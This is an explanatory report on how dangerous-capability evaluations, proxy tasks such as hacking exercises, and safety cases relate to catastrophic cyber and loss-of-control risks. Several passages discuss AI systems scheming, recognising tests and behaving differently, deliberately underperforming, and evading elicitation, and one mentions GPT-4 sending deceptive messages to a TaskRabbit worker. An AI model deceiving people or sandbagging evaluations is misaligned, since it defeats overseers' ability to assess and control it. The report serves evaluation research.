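# From risk models to proxy tasks and back: how AI evaluation results are connected to the risks they stand for

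## Risk models, proxy tasks and evaluation settings

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how it affects the people who use it. AI companies, government institutes and independent groups run evaluations before a new system is released. Some are meant to assess whether a system would make serious harm more likely, such as a large cyberattack, an epidemic from an engineered virus, or AI systems operating outside anyone's control. Evaluators can't cause such harms in order to study them, so they test something safer and argue from the result back to the harm. The evaluation is useful as evidence about risk only to the extent that this argument is sound.

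Suppose the worry is that a person with no training in hacking could shut down a power plant with an AI system's help. Evaluators will not test this on a working plant, so they give the AI system a set of hacking exercises on isolated computers, each with a deliberate weakness and a hidden string of characters to find. If the system solves 12 of 40 exercises, someone then has to judge whether that person might be able to shut down the plant with its help. That judgment depends on assumptions about who would attack, how the attack would run, what the exercises have in common with it, and how the same person would do without AI.

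In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) sketched a complete safety argument around much the same case. Their amateur is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst or an engineer who knows little or nothing about cybersecurity and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The target is critical national infrastructure, such as energy and water supply. With this amateur added, the example illustrates each of the basic terms.

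| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An event or activity that could cause harm | A company offers the public an AI system that can find security holes |
| Capability | Something an AI system is able to do | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in software |
| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its severity | The chance of an outage in a given year, and the damage it would do |
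| Risk model | A description of how harm would come about: who acts, against what, by which steps, with what damage | A data analyst enters the plant's network through a hole that the AI system found, and stops the turbines |
| Proxy task | A safe, feasible task that evaluators use to indicate ability at a harmful task they cannot test directly | The hacking exercise |
| Evaluation setting | The conditions of the test: who or what does the task, with which tools, attempts, time, safeguards and scoring | The AI system works alone, with a command line and ten attempts per exercise |
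| Threshold | The score or capability level at which evaluators take a result to signal unacceptable risk or to require safeguards | The score that a hacker with a year or more of professional experience would reach |
| Baseline | Performance, or level of risk, without the AI system under test | What the analyst manages with a search engine |
| Uplift | The difference an AI system makes to what a person or group can do, compared with the baseline | How much further the analyst gets with the AI system |

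This report uses "hazard" and "risk" as the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines them. Usage elsewhere is looser. Many authors write "threat model" instead of "risk model", and some count a dangerous capability as itself a hazard.

### Why a capability is not a measure of risk

The safety frameworks that AI companies publish are based mostly on capabilities. A framework sets a capability level, prescribes safeguards for any system that reaches it, and uses tests to determine whether a system has done so. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), hereafter the nine-scenario study, calls such rules "if-then scenarios". In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, hereafter the methodology paper, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that these thresholds do not address the risk itself. Capabilities, they write,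 "are only the source of risk". The tests do not cover how attackers behave, which targets they choose or what path leads to the damage.

Their own definition shows what is missing. They treat risk as a product:

risk = how often someone starts the chain of events × the probability that the whole chain succeeds × the harm if it does

For cyberattacks, they split the first term into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. They calculate the second term from the chance of success at each stage of the attack.

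As an example with invented numbers, suppose 40 amateurs a year each try once to shut down a plant. They have to get into the office network (a chance of 1 in 2), move from there to the machines that control the turbines (1 in 10), and cause a shutdown before the staff cut off their access (1 in 10). That gives an expected 0.2 successful attacks a year. If each one does $50 million of damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year.

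If the amateurs had an AI system that was perfect at getting into office networks and useless for everything else, the expected damage would double, to $20 million. A system that only raised the chance of crossing to the control machines, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 2, would multiply the damage by five. A system that improved nobody's skill but made an attack look easy enough that 400 people tried it instead of 40 would multiply the damage by ten. The first system would get a perfect score on an exercise in breaking into networks, even though it is the least harmful of the three, and the exercise would not measure the third system's effect at all.

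Capability thresholds still have an advantage, because a developer can measure a capability in its own laboratory before release but cannot measure the number of future attackers. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative standard of acceptable risk for a similar reason. They thought that tying test scores to a numerical limit would suggest a rigour that the field does not have. Both camps need a risk model to explain why a given score should matter, but they disagree about whether anyone can yet put defensible numbers into it.

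"Threshold" can mean two things in this debate. A risk threshold is a limit on the risk itself, such as the highest yearly probability of catastrophe that a regulator will tolerate. A capability threshold is a point on a test or on a scale of ability. Evaluations can directly show only whether a system has crossed a capability threshold.

Uplift has a similar ambiguity. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an uplift study compares people who have the AI system with people at some baseline, such as ordinary internet access, and any difference counts. Goemans and colleagues count only help that lifts an attacker to the next tier of skill, in this case from technical non-expert to "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. By that definition, a system that lets the data analyst run twenty clumsy attacks in the time of one provides no uplift,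 even though it increases the threat to the plant. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for a framework that also covers the scale and frequency of attacks.

Whichever definition one prefers, the 12 solved exercises mean little without a baseline. The AI system looks harmless on this evidence if the analyst solves 11 with a search engine and an apprentice solves 25, but not if the analyst solves none and the apprentice 10. In an explainer on AI safety evaluations, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University makes the same point about dangerous knowledge, noting that a test can show that a model provides some piece of information without showing how easily anyone could have found it elsewhere.

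### The hacking exercise and other stand-ins

Security specialists call the exercise in the example a capture-the-flag exercise. Its author sets up a target system and hides a "flag" in it, usually a random string. The only practical way to obtain the string is to use the skill under test, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it to read a file that should be off limits. Grading is easy because the solver either produces the string or does not, so a computer can check thousands of attempts. The author can also set the difficulty, from locating a known flaw in code with the help of a short description to finding a new flaw that existing search tools cannot detect. Even long attacks on simulated networks usually fit the format.

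These conveniences also make the exercise less like a real attack. The solver knows that a flag exists and that somebody meant it to be found. In a simple exercise, no defenders monitor the network and noisy activity carries no penalty. The solver also only has to read a string, which is a different task from stopping a turbine.

Evaluators use proxy tasks despite their limited realism because the alternatives are worse. Attacking a real plant is a crime, and a successful attack would cause the harm the test was meant to assess. The same applies in biology, where CSET notes that evaluators carry out no attacks and instead measure intermediate steps, such as whether a model supplies relevant information or shortens the planning. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, lists the practical limits on realistic tasks: legal and ethical restrictions,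 the cost of computing, and the amount of human supervision required. It also found that the same AI system can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so a trustworthy score takes repeated runs, which add time and expense. Counting real attacks after release would avoid the problem of realism, but the results would come too late to inform the release decision.

Tests can themselves cause harm. When evaluators tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release, they had it write deceptive messages that went to a real worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs. In the extreme case, a badly run test of whether a model can copy itself could leave copies on other computers.

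Evaluators must choose the conditions of a test as well as the task, because the same task can yield very different scores under different conditions. Goemans and colleagues distinguish three arrangements: the AI system works alone, it works with an evaluator who gives hints when it gets stuck, or human volunteers do the task with its help, which makes the test an uplift experiment. The right choice depends on the risk model. An uplift experiment suits a risk model in which a data analyst types questions into a chat window. An attacker with some programming skill might instead build the model into an agent, a program that lets it act on its own, and the agent could be more capable than the attacker. Scores also depend on tools, computing budget, further training and capability elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out the model's best performance.

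For this reason, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities from a scientific meeting in May 2026, calls for evaluation reports to specify the system version, its environment, the task, the elicitation procedure, the success criteria, and the assumptions that relate the observed behaviour to risk. Only the last item bears on the power plant. Without those assumptions, a reader learns that the system solved 12 exercises under reproducible conditions but has to guess why that result should be reassuring or worrying.

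### How the approach began

Proxy tests for catastrophic risk are a recent idea. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which gave the field much of its vocabulary, proposed that developers test for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It was written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. The paper called for two kinds of test: dangerous-capability evaluations, to establish whether a model could cause such harm, and alignment evaluations, to establish whether it was inclined to. The results would feed a risk assessment, which would guide decisions about training, release and security.

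As a rule of thumb, they also suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends of its own. The rule handles the missing factors by assuming the worst case for each. This is prudent while few models qualify, but once many do, the rule puts them all in the same class and doesn't help distinguish large risks from small ones.

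METR tried to extend the idea to a bound on risk. Its example autonomy protocol of March 2024 addressed AI systems that could do substantial harm from start to finish without waiting for a human. A small team was meant to complete the evaluation in about a month on a budget of a few million dollars. METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by the time a human would need, from a few minutes (a quick factual search) to more than 64 hours (finding a network vulnerability and writing a worm that turns the network into a botnet). Each level covers tasks four times as long as the level below. The evaluator adds up the model's average success rates at each level to get L, then calculates a "horizon" of 4^L ÷ 60 hours. In one of METR's illustrations, a model scores 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and 0 on the last two, so L is 3.34 and the horizon is about 1.7 hours.

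The protocol made only one firm statement about risk, and it was about low scores. If the horizon was below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that keeping the model, using it, releasing it or building a successor with up to four times the computing power would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. METR called this a very conservative bound, and said it had no general mapping from scores to safeguards that it felt able to defend. METR's *autonomy evals guide* labels the protocol a "beta", version 0.1. So even with a carefully built scale and an explicit probability, the link between them was expert judgement.

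Such a bound is useful only while models score badly. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, some developers were reporting by 2026 that their tests no longer rule out a "high" level of cyber or biological risk. For a weak model, reporting that it fails the exercises may be enough, but when a model passes them, someone has to estimate how much harm would follow, which relies far more on the risk model.

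### Three questions for any result

*Is the risk model complete?* A test can only cover the paths to harm that somebody has thought of. Shevlane and colleagues listed unknown threat models among the main limits of their proposal, and expected the problem to worsen with highly capable models, which might find routes that no evaluator had imagined. METR acknowledged that its tasks would miss some risks, such as those from an extraordinarily persuasive model that was poor at using computers. In the plant example, an evaluator who thinks only of software flaws will never test whether the AI system could persuade an employee to reveal a password.

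*Does the proxy stand for the step?* Someone has to show either that the exercises resemble what the attacker has to do, or that success at them predicts success at the real step for some less obvious reason. CSET compares the problem to a school exam, where a top mark doesn't necessarily mean that the pupil understands the subject or could apply it elsewhere. Developers can also spoil a good proxy by training on it, deliberately or because the questions leaked into the training data. The score then rises but no longer indicates anything about risk.

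*Does the result hold outside the test?* A test result can overstate or understate the risk. AI agents tend to be less reliable at real work than their benchmark scores suggest, so a high score may overstate it. But the worst behaviour that evaluators manage to provoke is only a lower bound on the worst that is possible, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute points out that some recent models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. The risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as the tools an attacker will be able to combine with it next year. A system that finds planted strings on a quiet test machine might fail in a power plant's network while operators are watching. It might also do better there than in the test, if a determined attacker spends several weeks getting the best out of it and the evaluators spent an afternoon.

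## The argument from failed tests to acceptable risk

When a developer reports that its model failed a set of hacking exercises and then releases the model, it usually doesn't state the reasoning that connects the test results to the release. Goemans and colleagues wrote that reasoning out as a draft template for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given context. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. The template uses an inability argument, the claim that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues chose this argument because it is the simplest and because developers were already relying on it, explicitly or implicitly.

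The full version is much longer than "the model failed, so it is safe", and most of the extra length consists of assumptions.

### The notation

The template uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "deploying this AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk". Evidence is whatever supports a claim directly, such as a test result, an expert's opinion or an outside review. An argument here is only the step between a claim and the claims below it. Claims near the top are too vague to check, but they become more specific further down, until a test result can support them.

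The argument relies mainly on two kinds of step. *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts. For example, the system poses no cyber risk if it poses none through phishing, none through malware, and so on. *Substitution* replaces a claim with one about something similar. For example, "the system is bad at finding security holes" becomes "the system failed these exercises in finding security holes".

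Either step can go wrong, so the author adds a *side-claim* explaining why it is legitimate. The side-claim for a decomposition is that the parts cover the whole, and for a substitution it is that the substitute is similar enough to what it replaces.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt some part of an argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used this template as their test case and distinguished three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of someone using the AI system to get into a plant's network. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. For example, a technician may have misconfigured the test machines so that nobody could have solved the exercises. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is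 sound. If all the exercises involve web servers and the plant runs on industrial controllers, a low score can be accurate but have little relevance to the plant.

### From unacceptable risk to a test score

The template's top claim covers all of a system's risks together. Goemans and colleagues don't try to defend it. They include it to show where their part would fit in a full safety case, which would have separate branches for cyber risk, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and any other major risks.

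Goemans and colleagues divide cyber risk into conventional attacks, which use well-understood techniques, and novel attacks, which would use methods nobody has seen yet. Every attack is one or the other, so the side-claim for this decomposition is true by definition, which is rare for a side-claim. But nobody can write a test for an unknown kind of attack, so the novel branch contains no test results, and it would be no stronger if a model failed every exercise. It depends instead on the developer watching for new attacks after release and taking the system offline if necessary. The paper lists developers' strong incentives not to do that as a defeater.

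Conventional attacks split further into risk models, each combining an actor, a harm vector (the method of attack) and a target. The template has seven tiers of actor, from a disgruntled worker who cannot code to a state that spends up to $1 billion on an operation. The methods include finding and exploiting software flaws, writing malware, and spear phishing, which uses personal information to trick people into revealing secrets. The targets range from weakly defended ones to critical infrastructure with constantly updated defences. Evaluators may not know all the methods, because governments keep some secret.

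Goemans and colleagues work out one branch in full, the one about the data analyst from the power plant example. The table follows that branch from the risk model down to a score. The scores are invented.

| Claim | Side-claim needed to infer it from the row below |
|---|---|
| The AI system cannot raise the analyst to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | The exercises and the pass marks are adequate stand-ins for the real thing |
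| On a suite of discovery exercises and a suite of exploitation exercises, the AI system does not bring the analyst up to an apprentice's score | The test arrangements cover the ways in which the analyst might use the system |
| In each arrangement, such as automated runs with hints from an evaluator, the score stays below the apprentice's | The evaluators made no material errors and drew out the system's best performance |
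| Result: 12 of 40 exercises solved, against 25 for apprentices | None: this is the evidence |

The side-claim in the first row has two parts, one about the exercises and one about the pass marks. The pass marks depend on what analysts and apprentices score unaided. The best way to measure these scores is to have people try the exercises, although volunteers may be less motivated than real attackers. Experts can also estimate the scores.

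A threshold on the total score also doesn't show which exercises the system solved. Suppose the apprentices solve the 25 easiest exercises, while the AI system solves 12, including three that no apprentice can do. The system is well below the threshold, but an analyst who needs one of those three skills now has help that no apprentice could give. Goemans and colleagues list a version of this problem as a defeater: combined scores may not represent the full breadth of a real-world ability. They also list commercial pressure to release a model, which might lead evaluators to choose exercises it does badly on.

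Another gap, which they don't list, is that a fully automated test scores the AI system alone, whereas the claim is about an analyst using the system. Only a test with a person in it can detect what the two can do together. If the system solves 12 exercises and gets most of the way through another 15, an analyst who can spot its mistakes might solve 25 with its help, even though neither could do so alone.

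### What a failed exercise rules out

The whole branch depends on the inference that if a system fails the exercises, it cannot help with the attack. This is valid only if passing is *necessary* for the dangerous ability, meaning that every system that could help with the attack would also pass the exercises. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) states this condition explicitly. Goemans and colleagues are less consistent. When they introduce proxy tasks, they ask only that performance on them be "correlated" with the dangerous capability, but in the next paragraph they treat the tasks as adequate if failing them "implies" that the risk model is of no concern.

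Correlation is a much weaker condition. Imagine 100 AI systems, and suppose that somebody knew the truth about each of them:

| | Fails the exercises | Passes the exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Could help the analyst shut down a plant | 4 | 16 |
| Could not | 72 | 8 |

Passing the test and being dangerous are strongly correlated here (about 0.66). A failed test is evidence of safety, since it lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 20 in 100 to 4 in 76, or about 5%. But it does not imply safety, because four of the systems that failed are dangerous. Whether 5% is low enough depends on what would happen if a developer released one of those four. Every claim in the template is either true or false, so the template has no place for a figure like 5%.

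*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) explicitly relies on correlation. It proposes that researchers measure how well results on a safe task predict results on similar tasks before they extend the findings to less similar ones. It suggests a threshold of R² above 0.25 on data not used to fit the prediction, which roughly means that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in outcomes. The invented exercises above have an R² of 0.43, so they would meet this threshold, yet one in 19 systems that failed them would still be dangerous.

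The implication usually fails because there is a second route to the harm. Suppose the plant's engineers use a remote-maintenance program whose maker announced a security flaw eight months ago and released a fix, which the plant has not installed. An AI system that does very badly on the discovery exercises could still help the analyst, because it only has to match the program's version number to a public list of flaws and adapt attack code that someone else has posted. Or the engineers may never have changed the factory password, in which case the analyst doesn't need to exploit a flaw at all. The scores on both suites would be accurate but would have no bearing on whether the analyst gets in.

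An evaluator could respond by adding exercises on known flaws and factory passwords. Each addition covers one more route, but the argument still needs the side-claim that no others remain. Easier exercises also help, because it is more plausible that an attacker's assistant must be able to do them. Barrett and colleagues' checklist for writing safety cases gives the example of an evaluator who notices that a proxy task is particularly difficult and replaces it with an easier one. A system that cannot find a flaw even when given a description of it is unlikely to be much use to the analyst, whereas one that fails only on flaws that no existing tool can find might be very useful.

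Google DeepMind faced the same difficulty in its published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case addressed scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming system could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances). Lacking either would be enough for safety, and DeepMind used proxy tasks to argue that the model fell short.

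*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), an outside review of this safety case, offers two examples of severe harm that involved no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and lost more than $460 million. Both were accidents under ordinary oversight, and each required only a single accepted change. If people can do that much damage by mistake, it is not obvious that a system with harmful goals would need exceptional stealth. Knight Capital is the weaker example because its loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike failure meets that threshold, with estimated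 losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.

The reviewers also asked how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claims were true than if they were false. They judged that the model's failures gave moderate support to the narrow claim that it did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks. The decision to deploy depends on whether the model lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment, and they judged that the failures gave only weak support to that claim.

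A pass can also mislead. Of the 100 imaginary systems, 8 pass the exercises but are harmless. Such a system might break into isolated test machines but be useless for getting from a plant's office network to its turbine controls. Passing would prove danger only if it were *sufficient* for the harm, and it rarely is, because the rest of the attack can still fail.

A pass establishes a lower bound, that the system can do at least this much. A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether a better method would have revealed more capability. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaw, but with new supporting software it exploited 71% on a single attempt.

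### The easiest attack, and all the attacks together

Nobody can test every combination of actor, method and target. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the "easiest" risk models, those in which the least sophisticated capabilities could cause harm. They reason that if an AI system cannot help even with these, it is unlikely to be a serious concern under the other risk models.

This doesn't necessarily follow, because uplift depends on what the attacker lacks. It would follow if any system able to help with a hard attack could also help with an easy one. But suppose an attack has five steps, and the AI system is excellent at one of them, taking apart the plant's control software to see how it works, and bad at the other four. The analyst can't do any of the five steps, so he or she still gets nowhere with the system's help. A professional team that can already do the other four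 gets the one step it was missing. An evaluator who tested only the easy risk model, with the analyst as the attacker, would have missed the uplift to the professional team.

Barnett and Thiergart give two reasons to expect cases like this. AI systems learn very differently from people and may have very different strengths. A system that performs below human level could also still enable unprecedented attacks through automation. The assumption was safest when models were too weak to help a professional with anything, and it becomes less safe as they grow very strong at some tasks while remaining poor at others.

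The argument also assumes that acceptable risks add up to an acceptable total. In a footnote, Goemans and colleagues simply assume this for the cyber risk models. For the risk domains at the top of the template, they say a full safety case would have to support the assumption, probably with assessments by governments or other third parties.

The argument could fail because small risks can add up to a much larger one. An AI system could uplift actors in six tiers, all but the top one, which has no higher tier to reach. Combining these six tiers with three kinds of target and the three methods in the template gives 54 risk models. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of leading to a disaster, and that this seems tolerable for any one of them. If they are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 5% a year. This estimate covers only conventional cyberattacks and one AI system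 from one developer.

Goemans and colleagues could not have run this check on their own template, because they chose a qualitative standard of acceptable risk. The check requires adding up probabilities, and verdicts of "acceptable" cannot be added up.

### Declaring the assumptions and defending them

*Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, appeared in the same month as the template. It lists three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model is safe because it failed its tests. Evaluators must have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. The proxy tasks must be valid in the strict sense that a model has to be able to do them in order to cause the harm. Evaluators must also have drawn out what the model can do. The template includes versions of all three assumptions as side-claims.

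More assumptions come in when a developer uses tests of today's model to decide whether it is safe to train the next one. The usual plan is to watch for precursor capabilities, lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and to stop when a model shows them. Barnett and Thiergart find seven assumptions in this plan:

- Evaluators have covered the threats that the next model could pose.
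- The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursor capabilities.
- The dangerous capabilities cannot develop without the precursors.
- Evaluators have drawn out the precursors that are there.
- The gap in computing power between precursor and danger is large enough for a test to fall inside it.
- Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms.
- Their forecasts are accurate.

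Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about misuse by people than about AI systems that act on their own. For misuse, evaluators might justify the three assumptions about existing models if they know the attackers' options as well as the attackers do. Access to versions of the model that attackers can't get, such as one without safety training, would also help. But an autonomous system might cause harm in ways that don't require competence at the proxy tasks, and Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could rule this out. They also hold that nobody can rigorously justify the third and fifth assumptions about future models at present.

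They propose that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and the reasons for them, except where publication would be dangerous. Third-party experts would review the reasons. If a developer doesn't list its assumptions, or the reviewers find the reasons inadequate, development should not continue. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

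The publication requirement is much easier to accept than the halt. It puts little burden on a developer and gives critics something specific to dispute. The halt would stop any high-risk project whose safety plan depends on precursor tests, since by Barnett and Thiergart's own account several of the necessary assumptions cannot yet be justified. They may well think that is the right result, but they do not say how high "very high" is or who would choose the reviewers, and under a rule this strict most cases would depend on those details.

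*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) makes a narrower demand. It asks NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require supporting materials for certain claims, including claims that a model lacks a worrying capability or has not crossed a threshold. Outsiders could then check the tests, though not the risk model behind them.

Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's safety case. They could not find a definition of "severe harm" in the paper, or tell whether "internal deployment" meant a research team or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. Nor could they tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. DeepMind had listed defeaters of its own and said the argument would still hold in the near future, but it did not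 estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. The reviewers still praised the safety case as unusually explicit, and they could raise most of these objections only because DeepMind had published it.

### Why many probable claims make a weak conclusion

Even if a developer has declared every assumption and each one is probably true, the top claim can still be doubtful, because it depends on all of them being true.

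Barrett and colleagues worked this out for a small piece of the cyber template's branch on novel attacks, using a safety-engineering method called Assurance 2.0. The developer claims that it can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the AI system offline within seven days, allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. Each of these three claims depends on its evidence and on a side-claim about that evidence, which makes six parts. The seventh is the side-claim that there are no delays between the stages.

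They gave the parts illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. If the parts are independent, the chance that all seven hold is the product:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

Each part is more likely than not to hold, but the chance that they all hold is about one in six. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, which are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. They total 1.5, and subtracting that from 1 gives a negative number, so the guaranteed confidence is zero. To reach 95% for this fragment alone, each part would need a probability of about 99.3% by either method. A complete safety case would be far larger. With 50 independent parts, each 99% certain, the chance that they all hold is only about 60%.

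Adding the doubts gives a valid lower bound however the parts are related. Only the product requires independence, although Barrett and colleagues describe both methods as assuming it. Independence is doubtful here, since the same budget and staff might support both detection and shutdown. If the parts tend to hold or fail together, the true figure is higher than the product.

The methods also penalise thoroughness, because an author who writes out ten side-claims gets a lower number than one who makes the same argument without them. Barrett and colleagues report that the creators of Assurance 2.0 attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend using them to compare arguments or to find where more work would help most. In an interview study that the paper cites, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of such numbers and one had a positive view.

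A safety case could be stronger if it had separate lines of argument, each sufficient on its own. If two such lines each have an 80% chance of being sound, and they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. DeepMind's safety case has this form, because either a lack of stealth or a lack of situational awareness would be enough to support its conclusion. But both lines rest on the same model failing proxy tests. If the model was deliberately underperforming, or if such tests are a poor guide to behaviour in deployment, both lines could be unsound for the same reason.

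Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate how likely the template's own defeaters are to hold. They queried 50 copies of a language model, GPT-4o-mini, over several rounds, imitating the Delphi method for combining expert judgements. Seven of the eight defeaters were rated between 62% and 73% likely, including the one about evaluators choosing convenient tasks under pressure, at 66%. The eighth, that a scheming model could get past the fine-tuning that evaluators use to reveal hidden abilities, was rated 19% likely. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, which shows that the model's answers are consistent but not that they are accurate. The method had done well on a selected set of forecasting questions, but unlike those questions, the ones about defeaters don't have answers that somebody can eventually check.

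Assurance 2.0 is stricter about defeaters than about probabilities. A claim counts as unsupported while any defeater affecting it is unresolved, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level claim. The published template still has unresolved defeaters, so by that standard it does not yet support its conclusion. Goemans and colleagues offer it as a proof of concept and leave the defeaters to be resolved in a full safety case.

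### When the model passes

An inability argument depends on the model failing a test. A model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, but the developer can no longer use this argument to call it safe.

One response is to switch to harder exercises that the model still fails. The argument gets weaker each time, because it is less plausible that an attacker's assistant must be able to do the harder exercise. An inability argument can therefore become much weaker well before a model passes every exercise. Another response is to shift the argument to more skilled actors. The developer concedes that the system can turn analysts into apprentices, but argues that it cannot turn experienced practitioners into experts. Even if that is true, the developer needs another reason to think that the newly capable analysts are an acceptable risk.

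The remaining option is to accept that the system could cause harm and argue either that safeguards prevent it (a control argument) or that the system consistently behaves well (a trustworthiness argument). Barrett and colleagues thought in early 2025 that inability arguments might be adequate for the models of the time, but expected developers to need the other kinds as models became more capable.

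*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a control argument for a system capable of serious harm. The argument depends on the claims that the system is restricted from using its harmful capabilities, that nobody will modify it so that it can use them, and that nobody will steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). To support these claims, evaluators have to attack the restrictions and someone has to vouch for the company's security, because a score on hacking exercises supports none of them.

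The same paper counts trained refusal of dangerous requests, alongside incapacity, as an intrinsic limit on a system. In the template of Goemans and colleagues, refusal could not support an inability claim, because that claim has to hold even without safeguards. This stricter usage seems better, because a model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, and anyone who obtains the weights can try to train the refusal away.

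In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) adapted DeepMind's scheming case to an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, which they could use to build their own control argument. They also noted that frontier AI developers do not currently make these safety cases available.

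The exercises are still useful in such an argument. If a developer knows that its model brings analysts up to an apprentice's level and no further, it has some idea of which attackers the safeguards have to stop. But how reliable the safeguards need to be depends on how much harm those attackers would do without them, and the developer can't determine that from the scores.

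## Deriving tasks from incident records and threat analysis

A safety argument about cyberattacks needs a list of attacks and tests for the steps in each one. Goemans and colleagues worked out one example, the amateur's attack on the power plant, and left the rest to whoever writes a complete safety case. Two teams have published procedures for drawing up such a list and matching tests to it. Murray and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, combine existing lists of attackers and targets and ask how likely an attacker is to succeed at each step. At Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, started from records of how attackers use AI and asked what resources each step takes. SaferAI borrowed DeepMind's list of attack types, but the two approaches can lead to different choices of which steps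 to test.

### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

A scenario in the methodology paper combines an actor, a target and a vector, much like the risk models in Goemans and colleagues' template. Murray and colleagues recommend taking each from an established list so that others can repeat the exercise. For actors, they use a scale from RAND, an American research institute, that runs from OC1 (amateur attempts by hobbyists) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable states). For targets, they use official American and British lists of critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, healthcare and financial services. For vectors, they use DeepMind's seven attack types, which include phishing, malware and denial of service (making a service unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic).

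Combining the three lists gives 560 possible scenarios. The paper doesn't show the multiplication, but five levels of actor, the 16 sectors on the American list and seven attack types would produce that number.

For the nine-scenario study, the SaferAI team narrowed down the possible scenarios with advice from four cybersecurity experts over several rounds. The team grouped the sectors into four types of target and replaced DeepMind's attack types with fuller descriptions, because some, such as phishing, are only one step of an attack. It then favoured attacks that have been common in the past, dropped unrealistic ones, kept only those where it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and removed near-duplicates.

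| Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Firms with money or valuable data | Phishing and fraudulent business email |
| OC2 | Firms with money or valuable data | Data theft and extortion, using purchased passwords |
| OC2 | Firms with money or valuable data | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
| OC3 | Firms with money or valuable data | Denial of service |
| OC3 | Small firm | Ransomware, entering through a flaw in a public-facing application |
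| OC3 | Large firm | The same |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | Crossing from the office network to the industrial controls, then sabotage |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | The same |
| OC5 | Government, defence or communications | Espionage with malware that keeps changing its form |

The two ransomware scenarios form a pair, as do the two infrastructure scenarios. The team wanted to see whether AI would let the same attackers move up to larger and better-defended victims.

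The list doesn't include an amateur shutting down a power plant, and the SaferAI team gives hobbyist attacks on critical infrastructure as its example of an unrealistic combination. That is a fair description of the world without AI, but Goemans and colleagues wanted their tests to settle whether AI could change it. The SaferAI team had a practical reason to avoid such cases. If no amateur attempts the attack today, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero. Someone would have to choose an absolute number of future attackers with almost nothing to base it on.

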